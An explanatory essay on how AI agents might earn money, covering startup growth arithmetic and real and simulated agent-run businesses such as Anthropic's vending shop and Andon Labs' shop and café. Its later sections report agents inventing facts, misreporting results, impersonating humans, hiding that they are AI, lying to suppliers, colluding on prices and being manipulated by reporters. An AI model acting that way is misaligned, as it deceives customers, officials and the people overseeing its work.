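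Suppose a shipment is worth $50,000 and an unvetted trucker loses or steals it 2% of the time. A promise to cover the loss is worth at least $1,000 to the customer. If the broker's checks reduce the risk to 0.5%, the broker pays out $250 on average and can keep up to $750, less the cost of the checks. A capable agent could do the checking very well. But the customer also has to believe that the broker will have $50,000 if the shipment is lost. An owner who starts with $350 would need an insurer or an established broker to guarantee the payment, and would have to give them part of the fee.

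## Software startups

A software company can start selling without an insurer, and it can sell the same work many times. A freelancer who builds a sales dashboard for $200 gets paid once, while a company that rents the same dashboard to 10,000 customers at $20 a month takes in $200,000 a month, and each extra customer adds little cost beyond computing. A startup can therefore earn much more than a freelancer, but it usually earns nothing at first, and many startups never earn anything.

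### From idea to money

A software startup has to build a product, find customers, charge them, and keep them. Its owner can also sell shares or the whole company.

Skill at a computer saves the most time in building the product. A capable agent might write in a week what takes a small team three months. It can start charging within minutes once its owner has an account with a payment processor. It has less control over how long the other stages take, because they depend on other people. An agent can email thousands of prospects and give a demonstration at any hour, but it can't make anyone reply, and a large company may take months to approve a purchase. Quick bug fixes and good support help keep customers, but the owner won't know whether a yearly subscriber will renew until the year ends. If the owner sells the company, the agent could prepare the accounts overnight, but the buyer's lawyers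 would still want weeks to check them.

Stripe, which processes online payments, runs Atlas, a service that helps founders incorporate. About 23,000 companies used Atlas in 2025. Stripe reports that 20% of Atlas startups now get a paying customer within 30 days of incorporating, more than double the share in 2020. Some of the other 80% were presumably still building their products, but coding agents were widely available by then, so slow programming probably doesn't explain most of the wait for a paying customer.

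Building a product quickly can also get the founder paid sooner. Ewens and Stanton (2020) found that in companies backed by venture capital (money from investors who buy shares in young firms), founders who run the company get substantially more cash pay once the first product exists.

### How long growth takes

If a product starts at $1,000 of monthly revenue and grows at a steady rate g, the time it takes to reach $1 million a month is

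> months = ln(1,000) / ln(1 + g)

| Monthly growth | Months from $1,000 to $1 million a month | Total with a three-month build | Total with a one-week build |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 72 | 75 | 73 |
| 20% | 38 | 41 | 38 |
| 50% | 17 | 20 | 17 |

Raising growth from 20% to 50% a month saves 21 months, while cutting the build from three months to one week saves less than three months at any growth rate. The faster build matters more when the company has a competitor, because at 50% monthly growth a company that starts 2.75 months before an identical rival has about three times the rival's revenue until one of them reaches its revenue ceiling.

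The growth rate depends on what it costs to win a customer and how long customers stay. If a company spends all the money it has left after computing and fees on finding new customers, then

> monthly growth = monthly margin per customer / cost of winning a customer − share who cancel each month

A hypothetical app charges each customer $20 a month and spends $5 of that on computing and fees. It pays $60 in advertising for each new customer and loses 5% of its customers a month. Its monthly growth is therefore 15/60 − 5%, or 20%. The next table changes one of these numbers at a time.

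| Change | Monthly growth | Months to $1 million a month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 20% | 38 |
| Computing and fees fall from $5 to $2.50 | 24% | 32 |
| Cancellations fall from 5% to 2% | 23% | 33 |
| Winning a customer costs $30, not $60 | 45% | 19 |

Each of these changes saves more time than the faster build. The formula overestimates growth for large companies, because a company usually wins the easiest customers first and each later one costs more to win. But it shows why investors' money speeds up growth, since a company can use that money to spend more on advertising than its current revenue would cover.

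### Why ownership pays before profit

The app in this example has no net earnings while it grows, because it spends its whole margin on advertising. Its owner can still make money by selling shares. Buyers often price a young software company as a multiple of its run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year:

> value of the company = monthly revenue × 12 × multiple

After growing 20% a month for a year, the app has monthly revenue of about $8,900, or an annual run rate of $107,000. At 10 times its run rate, it is worth about $1.07 million, even if it has not yet made a profit. A buyer might accept that price because, after another year of the same growth, it would be only 1.1 times the app's run rate.

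A startup's owner can turn a high valuation into personal cash only by selling existing shares or the whole business. When the company issues new shares, the investors' money goes to the company.

The Israeli developer Maor Shlomo sold the whole of his business, Base44, to the website builder Wix in June 2025. Base44 lets people create apps by describing them in ordinary language. According to McKay, in *This 6-month-old AI startup just sold to Wix for $80 million*, Shlomo wrote its first line of code in December 2024, and the company reportedly made a profit of $189,000 in the month before the sale. Wix (2025) gives the price as about $80 million initially, plus performance-based payments through 2029. At $189,000 a month, Base44 would have needed about 35 years to earn the initial $80 million.

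Shlomo didn't keep all of that, since Wix said about $25 million would go on bonuses to keep Base44's employees (quoted in TechRadar's *Wix jumps on the vibe coding bandwagon with a new acquisition*, 2025). But the later payments were large. CTech's *Base44 milestone unlocks $38 million payout for founder Maor Shlomo* (2026) reports a run rate of about $150 million in May 2026. CTech later reported a further $41 million for Shlomo, which would take the total price above $150 million.

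The Israeli business newspaper Globes reports in *ביצת הזהב של Wix מוכיחה את עצמה; והתפקיד החדש של ניר זוהר* (2026) that Base44's run rate was only a few million dollars when Wix bought it and close to $250 million by November 2026. If "a few million" means $3 million to $5 million, Wix initially paid 16 to 27 times the run rate. Wix's shares were worth about $2.9 billion in November 2026, only 1.3 times Wix's run rate. Investors in Wix had far less future growth to pay for, because its revenue was growing by 13% a year.

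Base44 also shows that a run rate is a poor guide to profit. Wix (2026) said that Base44 had entered the year with a gross margin near zero, which means that computing and other direct costs took almost all of its revenue. Wix expected the margin to be about 60% in the second half of the year, after it introduced its own language model. Shlomo's payments depended on targets that Base44 could meet while earning Wix almost nothing.

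### The fastest companies

Two other makers of AI coding tools grew even faster. One is Anysphere, which four students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) founded in 2022 and which makes Cursor, a code editor with AI built in. Its run rate reached $100 million by January 2025, and the company announced in November 2025 that it had passed $1 billion, which implies growth of about 26% a month. Investors valued Anysphere that month at $29.3 billion, about 29 times its run rate.

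Lovable, a Swedish company whose product resembles Base44's, launched in November 2024. Eight months later, it announced a run rate of $100 million and raised $200 million at a valuation of $1.8 billion. One of its founders, Anton Osika, had already released a free coding tool that more than 50,000 people had bookmarked on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Many of the people most likely to try Lovable therefore knew his work before the company launched.

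Medvi, an American website that sells weight-loss drugs, is the smallest company with a claim to very large revenue. It isn't a software company, but its founder, Matthew Gallagher, used AI to write its code and advertising and to handle customer service. According to Mediaweek's *AI could make MEDVi $1b in sales* (2026), he started with $20,000, took in $401 million in 2025 and was on track for $1.8 billion in 2026, with his brother as his only colleague. The New York Times profiled the company in April 2026 as nearly fulfilling a prediction by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that one person with AI would build a billion-dollar business.

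That account has serious problems. The $1.8 billion is a sales projection, not the company's value or profit. Telecare Aware's *NY Times’ highly questionable but glowing–and viral–portrait of AI-created GLP-1 e-prescriber* (2026) points out that Medvi also paid two other companies, OpenLoop Health and CareValidate, to provide the medical care and supply the drugs, so the work took far more than two people. The profile left out allegations of deepfake images and misleading advertisements, a warning letter from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and a class action lawsuit, according to Moneywise. Futurism (2026) reports Medvi's reply that the FDA had sent such letters to dozens of companies. If the allegations are true, some of the sales came from deceiving customers and don't show what an agent could earn lawfully. The case is better evidence that a tiny staff can run a large shop when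 suppliers do the regulated and physical work.

| Company | Result | People | Outside capital | Existing advantages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cursor | $1 billion run rate, November 2025 | over 300 | over $3 billion | MIT founders, early money from OpenAI's startup fund |
| Lovable | $100 million run rate, July 2025 | 45 | about $22 million before that month | Users of Osika's free tool |
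| Base44 | $80 million sale, June 2025 | 6 to 8 | none | Founder's earlier company, large early customers |
| Medvi | $401 million of sales, 2025 | 2, plus suppliers | none reported beyond the $20,000 start | Suppliers with doctors and pharmacies |

Base44 comes closest to what a capable agent might do. Globes' *Wix acquires Israeli vibe coding co Base44* (2025) says that Shlomo had hired all six of his employees only the month before the sale, and Çelebi's *Wix acquires AI coding startup Base44 for $80M* (2025) reports that he had reached 250,000 users without investors. But Shlomo was already known. He had co-founded the data company Explorium, and Base44's customers included the Israeli technology firms eToro and Similarweb. He sold Base44 because he needed distribution, a way to reach paying customers. He told SiliconANGLE (2025) that Wix was probably the only company that could give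 Base44 the "scale and distribution it needs". Most of Base44's growth came after the sale, and in 2026 Wix lowered its cash-flow forecast because it was spending more on selling and marketing Base44.

### What usually happens

These companies are famous because they succeeded. *The Burden of the Nondiversifiable Risk of Entrepreneurship* (Hall and Woodward, 2010) reports what founders of venture-backed companies received over about 20 years. Founders got $5.8 million on average when their companies were sold or went public, but almost three quarters got nothing, and a few got more than $1 billion. Even this sample is favourable, because most startups never attract venture capital.

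For a person, such uneven odds make founding a company less attractive than the average payoff suggests. In an earlier draft, which put the average at $4.4 million, Hall and Woodward calculated that a founder with a typical dislike of risk and less than $700,000 would have been better off in a salaried job. The risk matters less to the owner of a capable agent, because copies of the agent could run many startups at once, and the successes could pay for the failures. Even a hundred startups might be too few to earn the average, though. If one founder in 1,000 receives $1 billion, that payoff adds $1 million to the average, and an owner with a hundred startups has a 90% chance of having no such founder among them. The owner would also have to persuade investors to fund all hundred.

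Stripe compared the 100 highest-grossing private AI companies among its customers in July 2024 with promising companies from 2018 that sold software by subscription, according to Indie Hackers. The AI companies took a median of 11 months to reach a run rate of $1 million, compared with 15 months for the older group, and about 20 months to reach $30 million. Wing VC's *AI growing faster than SaaS* adds that these times are measured from a company's first sale, so they exclude the time spent building the product beforehand. A company that starts at $1,000 a month would need to grow about 50% a month to reach a $1 million run rate in 11 months. The 50% row in the growth table is therefore realistic only for the most successful companies.

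The $30 million figure warrants more caution. Stripe reported in its annual letter for 2024 that its top 100 AI companies took 24 months to reach only $5 million, which is hard to reconcile with $30 million in 20 months. Perhaps the faster figure counts only companies that reached $30 million.

Growth has sped up since then. According to SaaStr (2026), Stripe found that businesses that joined in 2025 were growing about 50% faster than the 2024 group, and that twice as many reached a $10 million run rate within three months of launch. But *More startups are hitting $10M ARR in 3 months than ever before* (Bort, 2026) reports that investors care more about whether the customers stay. A run rate assumes that this month's customers will pay for another eleven months, and a three-month-old company can't yet know whether they will.

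### More code, few extra users

AI coding tools have increased developers' coding activity much more than their software releases, which suggests that programming is not what holds startups back. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, when fewer developers were using AI. Developers who used every generation of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, made 180% more commits (saved batches of changes), but worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases (packaged versions that users can install).

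Demirer and colleagues think the gains shrink because people still have to review the code, combine it and decide what to publish. They model each stage of the work as needing both the output of the stage before and some human effort. If the earlier stage's output rises by a factor of A, then

> output of the next stage rises by a factor of (0.75 × A^(−3) + 0.25)^(−1/3)

The paper fits its constants to the results for autocomplete, which helps only with writing code. Even infinitely fast coding would raise the next stage's output by only 59%, and after all five stages between lines of code and releases, the formula gives only 9% more releases. The agents that developers work alongside raise releases by more, 20%, probably because they also do some of the later work. The paper calls its model highly stylized, so the exact percentages matter less than the pattern.

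Developers are releasing more software, but it has not attracted more users overall. The number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in early 2025 to about 100,000 by April 2026. Yet each month's new apps together got no more ratings in their first three months than before, and new Android apps and Chrome extensions got no more downloads. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%.

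The number of successful apps need not have fallen. A 50% rise in releases is enough to offset the drop from 21% to 14% in the share that reach ten ratings, and iPhone releases rose by more than that. But more apps seem to be dividing roughly the same amount of attention, so a founder with an average app should expect fewer users than before, even though the app costs less to build.

Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the new apps are worse or people don't find them. Their data cover barely a year of coding agents, and three months may be too short for a good product to spread. The data also leave out software that companies buy directly or build for themselves, which is a large part of the market. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) finds a similar surge on crates.io, a public code library for the programming language Rust, where growth in new packages jumped to 123% after agents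 arrived. The paper can't show that agents caused the jump or that the packages are useful.

### An agent that can sell

A capable agent could review, test and release software itself, so most of the human delays in that model would disappear. If new apps fail because they are poorly made, building better ones would be enough, but if they fail because nobody finds them, the agent would also have to market them.

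An agent could do some kinds of selling that are too expensive for people to do. Software companies usually save personal attention for large customers, because a salesperson's time costs too much to spend on someone who pays $20 a month. An agent could study a small shop's website, build a demonstration with the shop's own products and answer the owner's questions for a few dollars of computing. It could do this in every language from the first day. A speaker in Stripe's *Inside the AI economy* says AI companies now sell in 42 countries in their first year, compared with 25 for the fastest-growing software companies a few years ago. If better selling halved the cost of winning a customer in the earlier example, the app would reach $1 million a month 19 months sooner, about seven times as much time as a faster build would save.

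Much of this advantage would disappear once others had capable agents too. Shlomo said Base44 could replace entire categories of software by "enabling people to create software instead of buying it". A shop owner could ask a capable agent for a sales dashboard instead of paying $20 a month for one. A company like Wix could have its own agent copy a startup's product, so the company would pay only for what the agent couldn't copy, such as loyal customers or private data.

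Rivals would also compete for the same advertising space. In the example, each customer brings in $15 a month after computing costs and fees and stays for 20 months on average, so a new customer is worth up to $300. Equally capable sellers could bid the cost of winning one up from $30 towards $300. At $300, the formula gives monthly growth of 15/300 − 5%, or zero.

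## Businesses that AI agents have run

Nobody has yet seen a capable agent run a company, but several firms have given today's models real money and a real business. Four of these tests have reported results in some detail:

| Business | Models | Starting money | Length | Latest result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vending shop in Anthropic's office | Claude Sonnet 3.7, then 4 and 4.5 | about $1,000 | since March 2025 | few losing weeks by December 2025 |
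| Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco | Claude Sonnet 4.6 at opening | $100,000 | since April 2026 | down $62,000 by August 2026 |
| Andon Café in Stockholm | Google's Gemini, later an OpenAI model | over $21,000 | since April 2026 | still unprofitable in November 2026 |
| GutCheck, an iPhone app | GPT-5.6 Sol | $350 | 24 hours | no new revenue |

### The vending shop

Anthropic set up its shop with Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI agents. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop consisting of a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over the office messaging system. It could search the web and keep notes. Its emails went only to Andon Labs, whose staff restocked the shop and posed as the wholesaler.

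In about a month, the shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to less than $800. The steepest drop came when Claudius bought many metal cubes, a joke among the employees, and priced them below cost. It also missed easy profits. When an employee offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, that sells for $15 online, Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) states that none of the company's agents had made a meaningful profit by then, even though its staff regularly stepped in.

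The second phase went much better, according to Anthropic's December follow-up, *Project Vend* (2025). Anthropic switched to newer models and gave Claudius a web browser, a customer database and an inventory list that showed what each item had cost. Claudius could also collect payment before ordering. The business had far fewer weeks in which it lost money, and it expanded to a second machine in San Francisco and one each in New York and London.

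Because Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions together, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from better models. One of the most effective changes was requiring Claudius to research the price and delivery time before answering a request for a new product. It then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but both were realistic.

Anthropic's addition of a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive to supervise Claudius helped less. Discounts then fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, store credits doubled, and Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. The two agents sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". Cash ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots.

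In one message, Cash set a revenue target of $15,000 for the quarter, of which the shop had taken in $2,649.20. (Cash put the gap at $12,287.25, which is $63.55 too low.) Meeting this target every quarter would bring in $60,000 a year. Anthropic doesn't say whether its profit figures account for the cost of computing or of the time people spent stocking the machines and sorting out problems with customers. If those people worked ten hours a week at $25 an hour, they would cost $13,000 a year, or 22% of the $60,000.

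The shop also depended on customers who had mostly stopped trying to trick it. Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters test a similar machine in their newsroom. The reporters manipulated the agent into giving away its whole stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Futurism reports that the agent started with $1,000 and went broke by ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

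Andon's co-founder Lukas Petersson gives the most favourable assessment of the shop. He said in June 2026 that he doesn't think humans could do much better (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*), but the article includes no financial accounts to support this.

### A shop and a café

Andon's next two businesses had to pay rent. Observer reports that Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on Andon Market at $7,500 a month and gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a corporate card. Luna found contractors on Yelp, recruited two full-time workers and chose the stock, which included candles, snacks and books about AI. Andon Labs legally employs the workers and guarantees their pay. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, claims that Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, most without human input, and asks a "Board" for help when a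 tool breaks or the strategy is unclear.

Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna later estimated costs of about $14,300 a month and revenue of $6,000 to $8,000. The cost estimate looks too low, because two full-time workers on the city's minimum wage of about $19 an hour would cost about $6,600 a month. Subtracting those wages and the rent from the estimate leaves around $200 for stock, computing and everything else.

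After four months the shop was down $62,000, according to a New York Times report summarised in Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*. At the rate Luna estimated, it would have lost only $25,000 to $33,000. Fitting out and stocking the shop presumably accounted for much of the difference. If the whole loss came out of the original $100,000, the remaining $38,000 would last another five or six months at Luna's estimated rate. Andon wants to keep the shop open for the full three years, so it will probably have to add money. When SFGate visited in September, it found no customers, according to Slashdot.

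The Stockholm café opened in April 2026 under an agent called Mona. Republic World's *Human Barista, AI Boss?* reports that Andon told Mona to run the café profitably, be friendly and ask for new tools if it needed them. Mona arranged electricity and internet, obtained food permits, hired baristas and opened accounts with wholesalers. Mona spent most of its budget on setting up and had less than $5,000 left by the time the café had made $5,700 in sales.

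PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reports sales of 44,000 kronor, or about $4,700, in the café's first two weeks. One customer paid $952 for 300 coffees to give away, and a start-up paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months. If the total includes these two deals, they made up more than a quarter of it. The novelty of an AI-run café probably helped bring in both.

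The café's novelty seems to have worn off. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that by November, the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many of those days, running the model cost at least as much as the café took in. Even if the model were free to run, ten customers spending $10 each would bring in only $100, probably less than it costs to employ one barista for the day.

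Mona's decisions caused some of this. In the summer, Mona stopped ordering fresh food because the café was throwing away unsold pastries, according to Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026). The only food left was a wrapped chocolate ball that keeps at room temperature. A barista said groups came in at lunchtime, asked for food and left. Andon moved Mona to a newer OpenAI model, but the display case was still empty in November.

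A café that never throws food away is almost certainly stocking too little. Suppose a pastry costs $1 and sells for $4. Ordering one more raises expected profit whenever the chance of selling it is above 25%, so a café that orders the most profitable number will often have some left over. Cutting out pastries also loses sales of the coffee that people would have bought with them.

Andon gains from these businesses even when they lose money. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the San Francisco shop except to market Andon. The founders never expected the shop to be lucrative, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026), and they told Observer that they use it to improve their tests of AI systems. Andon also has a platform to sell. In September 2026 it announced that it was opening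 up Pion, which runs its own businesses. Y Combinator, an investor in Andon, says in its profile *Andon Labs* that the company builds "autonomous organizations without humans in the loop". Anthropic sells the models that ran two of Andon's businesses. Both companies have a reason to overstate how well their agents do, so the reported losses are more believable than Petersson's praise for the vending machines.

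### Businesses that exist only online

An app is a fairer test than a shop for an AI agent, which can't do physical work such as carrying boxes. Bottleneck Labs gave GPT-5.6 Sol full control of a Mac mini, an email address and unlimited computing. It told the agent to grow GutCheck, an app already on sale, as much as possible. After 24 hours, GutCheck had gone from 61 users to 66.

The lab's headline gives a loss of $447, but the agent's money fell by only $99.50, from $350 to $250.50. That is exactly what the agent budgeted for a campaign on a user-testing service, where it offered 50 testers an incentive to buy the app. The other $347.50 is probably the cost of running the model, which didn't come out of the $350. The agent processed 320.7 million tokens of input, so the cost would be about $1.08 per million, a plausible price when the model has already processed most of the input text.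 If so, the agent's computing cost about three and a half times as much as everything it bought, and each new user cost $89. The lab benefits from the attention that a story about a lying, spamming agent attracts, but the results it reported are unfavorable to the agent.

Running Unattended's *A business with nobody at the desk* sets a stricter test, in which an agent called Tally has a $100 prepaid card and 60 days to reach $10,000 in revenue. A person set up the accounts and then stepped back. Tally works in a few scheduled sessions a day and remembers earlier ones only through text files. Its rules forbid spam, fake reviews and pretending to be human.

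Tally sells a $39 guide to running an agent like itself, so the publicity it gets also advertises the guide. By the end of day 2 of its 60-day test, it had attracted 24 visitors and made no sales, though two days is too short to judge the outcome. Reaching $10,000 would take 257 sales. If 2% of visitors bought the guide, Tally would need about 220 visitors a day for the remaining 58 days. Tally had also found another agent selling similar kits that showed no revenue after about 200 days.

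Other agents report similarly small sums. Operation Talon's *Day 10* lists 25 products, more than 160 posts on X and $29 in revenue. Craft's *I am an autonomous AI agent* reports two sales totaling $54 in ten weeks, a rate of about $280 a year. Nobody has audited either figure.

One much larger claim also lacks published accounts. opcldatabase.pages.dev's *Non-Coder Gives OpenClaw Agent $100* (2026), which draws on a podcast interview, describes an agent that in 13 days built a paid online community with $8,374 in monthly revenue. The agent acted partly as an adviser, giving its owner, Robbie Houston, steps to carry out. Thirteen days is too short to show how many members would stay for a second month.

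Truth Terminal, the chatbot that the Metatrends newsletter credits with passing Suleyman's test, had much more money, but none of it is known to have come from selling a product or service. Apart from a gift from Marc Andreessen, almost all of it was the market value of donated coins. An anonymous user, not the chatbot, created the joke cryptocurrency GOAT in October 2024, and people sent slightly under 2 million of the 1 billion coins to Truth Terminal's wallet. The wallet was therefore worth more than $1 million once the price rose above about 50 cents a coin. Truth Terminal's posts helped raise that price.

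### Simulated businesses

A simulation can test an agent over a year of business without risking real money. In Andon's Vending-Bench, an agent runs a simulated vending machine. It emails suppliers, orders stock, sets prices and pays a daily fee. The Decoder reports that every model tested on the original version had runs that went wrong, often because the agent treated an order as delivered before it had arrived. The agents rarely recovered from these mistakes.

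Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a harder version with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is the agent's bank balance after a simulated year, averaged over five runs. Andon estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000.

In a version that Andon reported in August 2026, three models ran competing machines and could email one another. Claude Opus 5 did best, with an average balance of $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). That is 18% of Andon's estimate for a strong human, although the estimate is for a machine without these competitors. The models also began to coordinate prices, but GPT-5.6 Sol soon sold below the minimum it had proposed. Such agreements between competitors are illegal in the United States, so an agent restricted to lawful income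 would have to forgo any gains from them.

The OPPO AI Agent Team's *EcoGym* (2026) tests three kinds of business, each for up to 365 simulated days. The vending test, which resembles Andon's, has more than 600 products and limits the agent to four actions a day. In the freelance test, the agent finds jobs, does them and submits the results to an AI judge, while paying its living costs and avoiding burnout. In the third, the agent runs an online platform whose users gradually leave unless the agent keeps attracting them. The agent isn't told the rules behind demand or user growth and has to work them out.

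| Model | Vending, net worth | Freelance, income | Platform, average daily users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 11,272 | 2,697 | 1,396 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5,676 | 1,816 | 1,194 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1,844 | 242 | 1,595 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1,062 | 1,434 | 1,096 |

No model came first in all three businesses. These models are older than the ones in Andon's August test, so the ranking matters less than how much it changes between businesses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first at running the platform but last at freelancing among the nine models in the results. Only the freelance score measures income. The vending score includes unsold stock at its wholesale price, and the platform score counts users, who may never pay anything.

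Simulated profits are easier to make than real ones, mainly because the simulation supplies the customers. In EcoGym's vending test, a formula calculates daily sales from the price and the season, so a sensible price brings in buyers, whereas Luna could set a sensible price and still have no customers. Simulated costs are also much lower. Claude Opus 5's balance after a simulated year would pay Andon Market's rent for about six weeks.

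Bad behaviour has fewer consequences in a simulation. Republic World reports that one agent in a vending simulation promised refunds that it never paid and lied to suppliers about competitors' prices. A real customer could dispute the charge and warn others. But simulations also limit an agent's earnings, because it can't open a second machine or switch to a better business. A low score therefore isn't an upper bound on what it could earn elsewhere.

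### Why the agents struggled

The vending shop had a big advantage over the other businesses because its customers worked in the same building. GPT-5.6 Sol had to find customers online, and websites kept blocking it. It couldn't post on Reddit or Product Hunt, a site where people launch new products, and login errors stopped it from buying advertisements on Apple's and Meta's platforms. The founder of a patient support group gave it permission to promote the app on the group's forum, but a bot check stopped it, so it had to ask him to post instead. A better model would write better advertisements and fix some login errors, but it couldn't do much about websites that block software on purpose.

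AI agents that run businesses still give money away, though better models and stricter procedures have reduced this. In the first phase of Project Vend, Claudius offered Anthropic employees a 25% discount when they were almost its only customers. After someone pointed this out, it said it would end the discount codes, but brought them back within days. Anthropic suspects that training models to be helpful makes them run a business like a friend who wants to be nice. In 2026, Luna approved every request for time off, even when this left nobody to open the shop. GPT-5.6 Sol changed the price of its app six times in the last 12 hours and finally made it free.

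Agents have become better at keeping track of a business over a long period, at least in simulations, where the best models now finish a whole year with a profit. They still make mistakes in real businesses. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna fired a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after forgetting the lateness policy it had written. Mona placed ten orders with one supplier in 48 hours and wasted $106 on delivery fees. When about 25 Fortune journalists sent requests to another Andon agent, Vendo, it lost track of several orders and bought everything the night before the event. Petersson told Lichtenberg that the agent is very good at a single task but gets overwhelmed by a hundred at once. A capable agent could avoid this by giving different tasks to different copies of itself and keeping a shared list of orders.

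Agents have kept inventing facts through several changes of model. In 2025, Claudius told customers to send money to an account that didn't exist. It also spent part of a day claiming to be a person in a blue blazer who would deliver products by hand. A year later, Luna offered to send a worker money through the payment service Venmo, where it had no account, and Vendo recorded purchases that it hadn't made. Reliable records should help, as the inventory list did in Project Vend, but only if the agent checks them.

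There is much less evidence that better models are less likely to mislead people. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to buy users to make its results look better, and repeatedly emailed people who had tested the app. Mona impersonated an Andon employee when applying for an alcohol licence, because it believed officials would favour a human. Luna didn't always tell job applicants that it was an AI. The instructions probably made some of this worse, since an agent with 24 hours to grow a business has little to lose by annoying its users. An owner who wants customers next year would need rules like Running Unattended's, and might earn less at first by following them.

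None of these tests included a person running the same business under the same conditions. A gift shop paying $7,500 a month in rent might lose money under any manager, so Andon Market's losses can't show how much worse Luna is than a human. The empty display case in Stockholm is stronger evidence of bad management, because an experienced café owner would be unlikely to make that mistake for months. Some results are better than they would be in an ordinary business, since the experimenters supplied staff and publicity. A fairer comparison would give an agent and an experienced founder the same app, $350 each and a year to run the business.

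## What limits how fast an agent can start and grow

Starting a business involves a lot of waiting for other people. Suppose a sale takes 60 days, and the agent's own work of finding the customer, writing a proposal and answering questions fills 6 of them. During the other 54, the customer reads the proposal, compares it with others, asks a manager for approval and arranges the payment. Then

> time to payment = waiting + work / speed

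where speed is how many times faster the agent works than the person it replaces. An agent that works ten times as fast receives the money after 54.6 days. An infinitely fast one receives it after 54 days, which is only 10% sooner. The computer architect Gene Amdahl made the same argument about computers in 1967: extra processors speed up a program only a little if much of it has to run in sequence.

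Running more copies of the agent doesn't shorten the wait either. If a hundred copies each started a sale on the first day and every customer said yes, the owner would receive a hundred payments instead of one, but none would arrive before day 54.

Skill can help more than speed, because a skilled agent may need less from other people. Suppose the 54 days are six rounds of questions that each take the customer nine days. An agent that avoids three of the rounds by anticipating questions could cut the wait to 27 days. It could also choose customers who decide quickly, such as small shop owners rather than hospitals. But some waits, such as Upwork's five-day hold on a freelancer's money, are the same however good the work is.

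Waiting also slows growth when each sale has to pay for the next. If every sale brings in enough money and recommendations for two more, sales double every 60 days for a person and every 54 days for an infinitely fast agent. If neither runs out of customers, the person's sales grow about 68-fold in a year and the agent's about 108-fold, so the agent's 10% saving in time becomes a lead of about 60% in sales.

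### Contracts, property and liability

In the United States, an agent can make a contract for its owner. But it can't be a party to a contract or be liable for breaking one, according to Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025). Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Massachusetts's version, published by the Massachusetts General Court as *Automated transactions; contracts*, lets two electronic agents form a contract even if no person knew what the agents were doing. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* concludes that AI agents can probably bind their users in this way.

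A thousand copies could therefore sign deals for one owner without anyone reading them. But the Future of Privacy Forum points out that individuals who buy from an agent can cancel the transaction if they had no chance to prevent or correct an error, even their own. Asking customers to confirm their orders should usually prevent this.

Some states have ruled out legal personhood for AI, but this barely affects an agent's earnings because the money goes to its owner anyway. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) lists laws in Idaho, North Dakota and Utah. The Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) forbids government bodies to recognise AI as a legal person. In April 2026, Tennessee passed a law that excludes AI from its definition of a "person", according to FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025).

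The owner is also responsible for the agent's mistakes. National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026) describes a California rule, in force since January 2026, that stops people who use AI from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A company usually limits its owner's losses to the money in the company. Even so, a thousand copies can each make an expensive mistake before anyone notices, so a careful owner would add copies gradually.

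Delaware, the legal home of more than two thirds of Fortune 500 companies, is considering a new type of company that an AI agent would manage. In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) explain that an artificial intelligence company, or AIC, could hold property, take on debts and sue in its own name. Both have a stake in the idea, since John Nay runs Norm Ai, which leads the project with the state, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State. The AIC would own the property, and one person or ordinary company would own the AIC, so the agent itself would own nothing. The owner wouldn't have to pay the AIC's debts unless it had left the AIC short of capital or used it for fraud or a wilful violation of law.

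An AIC wouldn't be a quick way to start. The June draft of the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) requires applicants to already have a Delaware company. A committee then has 30 days to decide and can give itself another 30. The AIC must hold at least as much cash as the Secretary of State requires. An AIC can't own another AIC, so an agent couldn't use one to create a chain of them.

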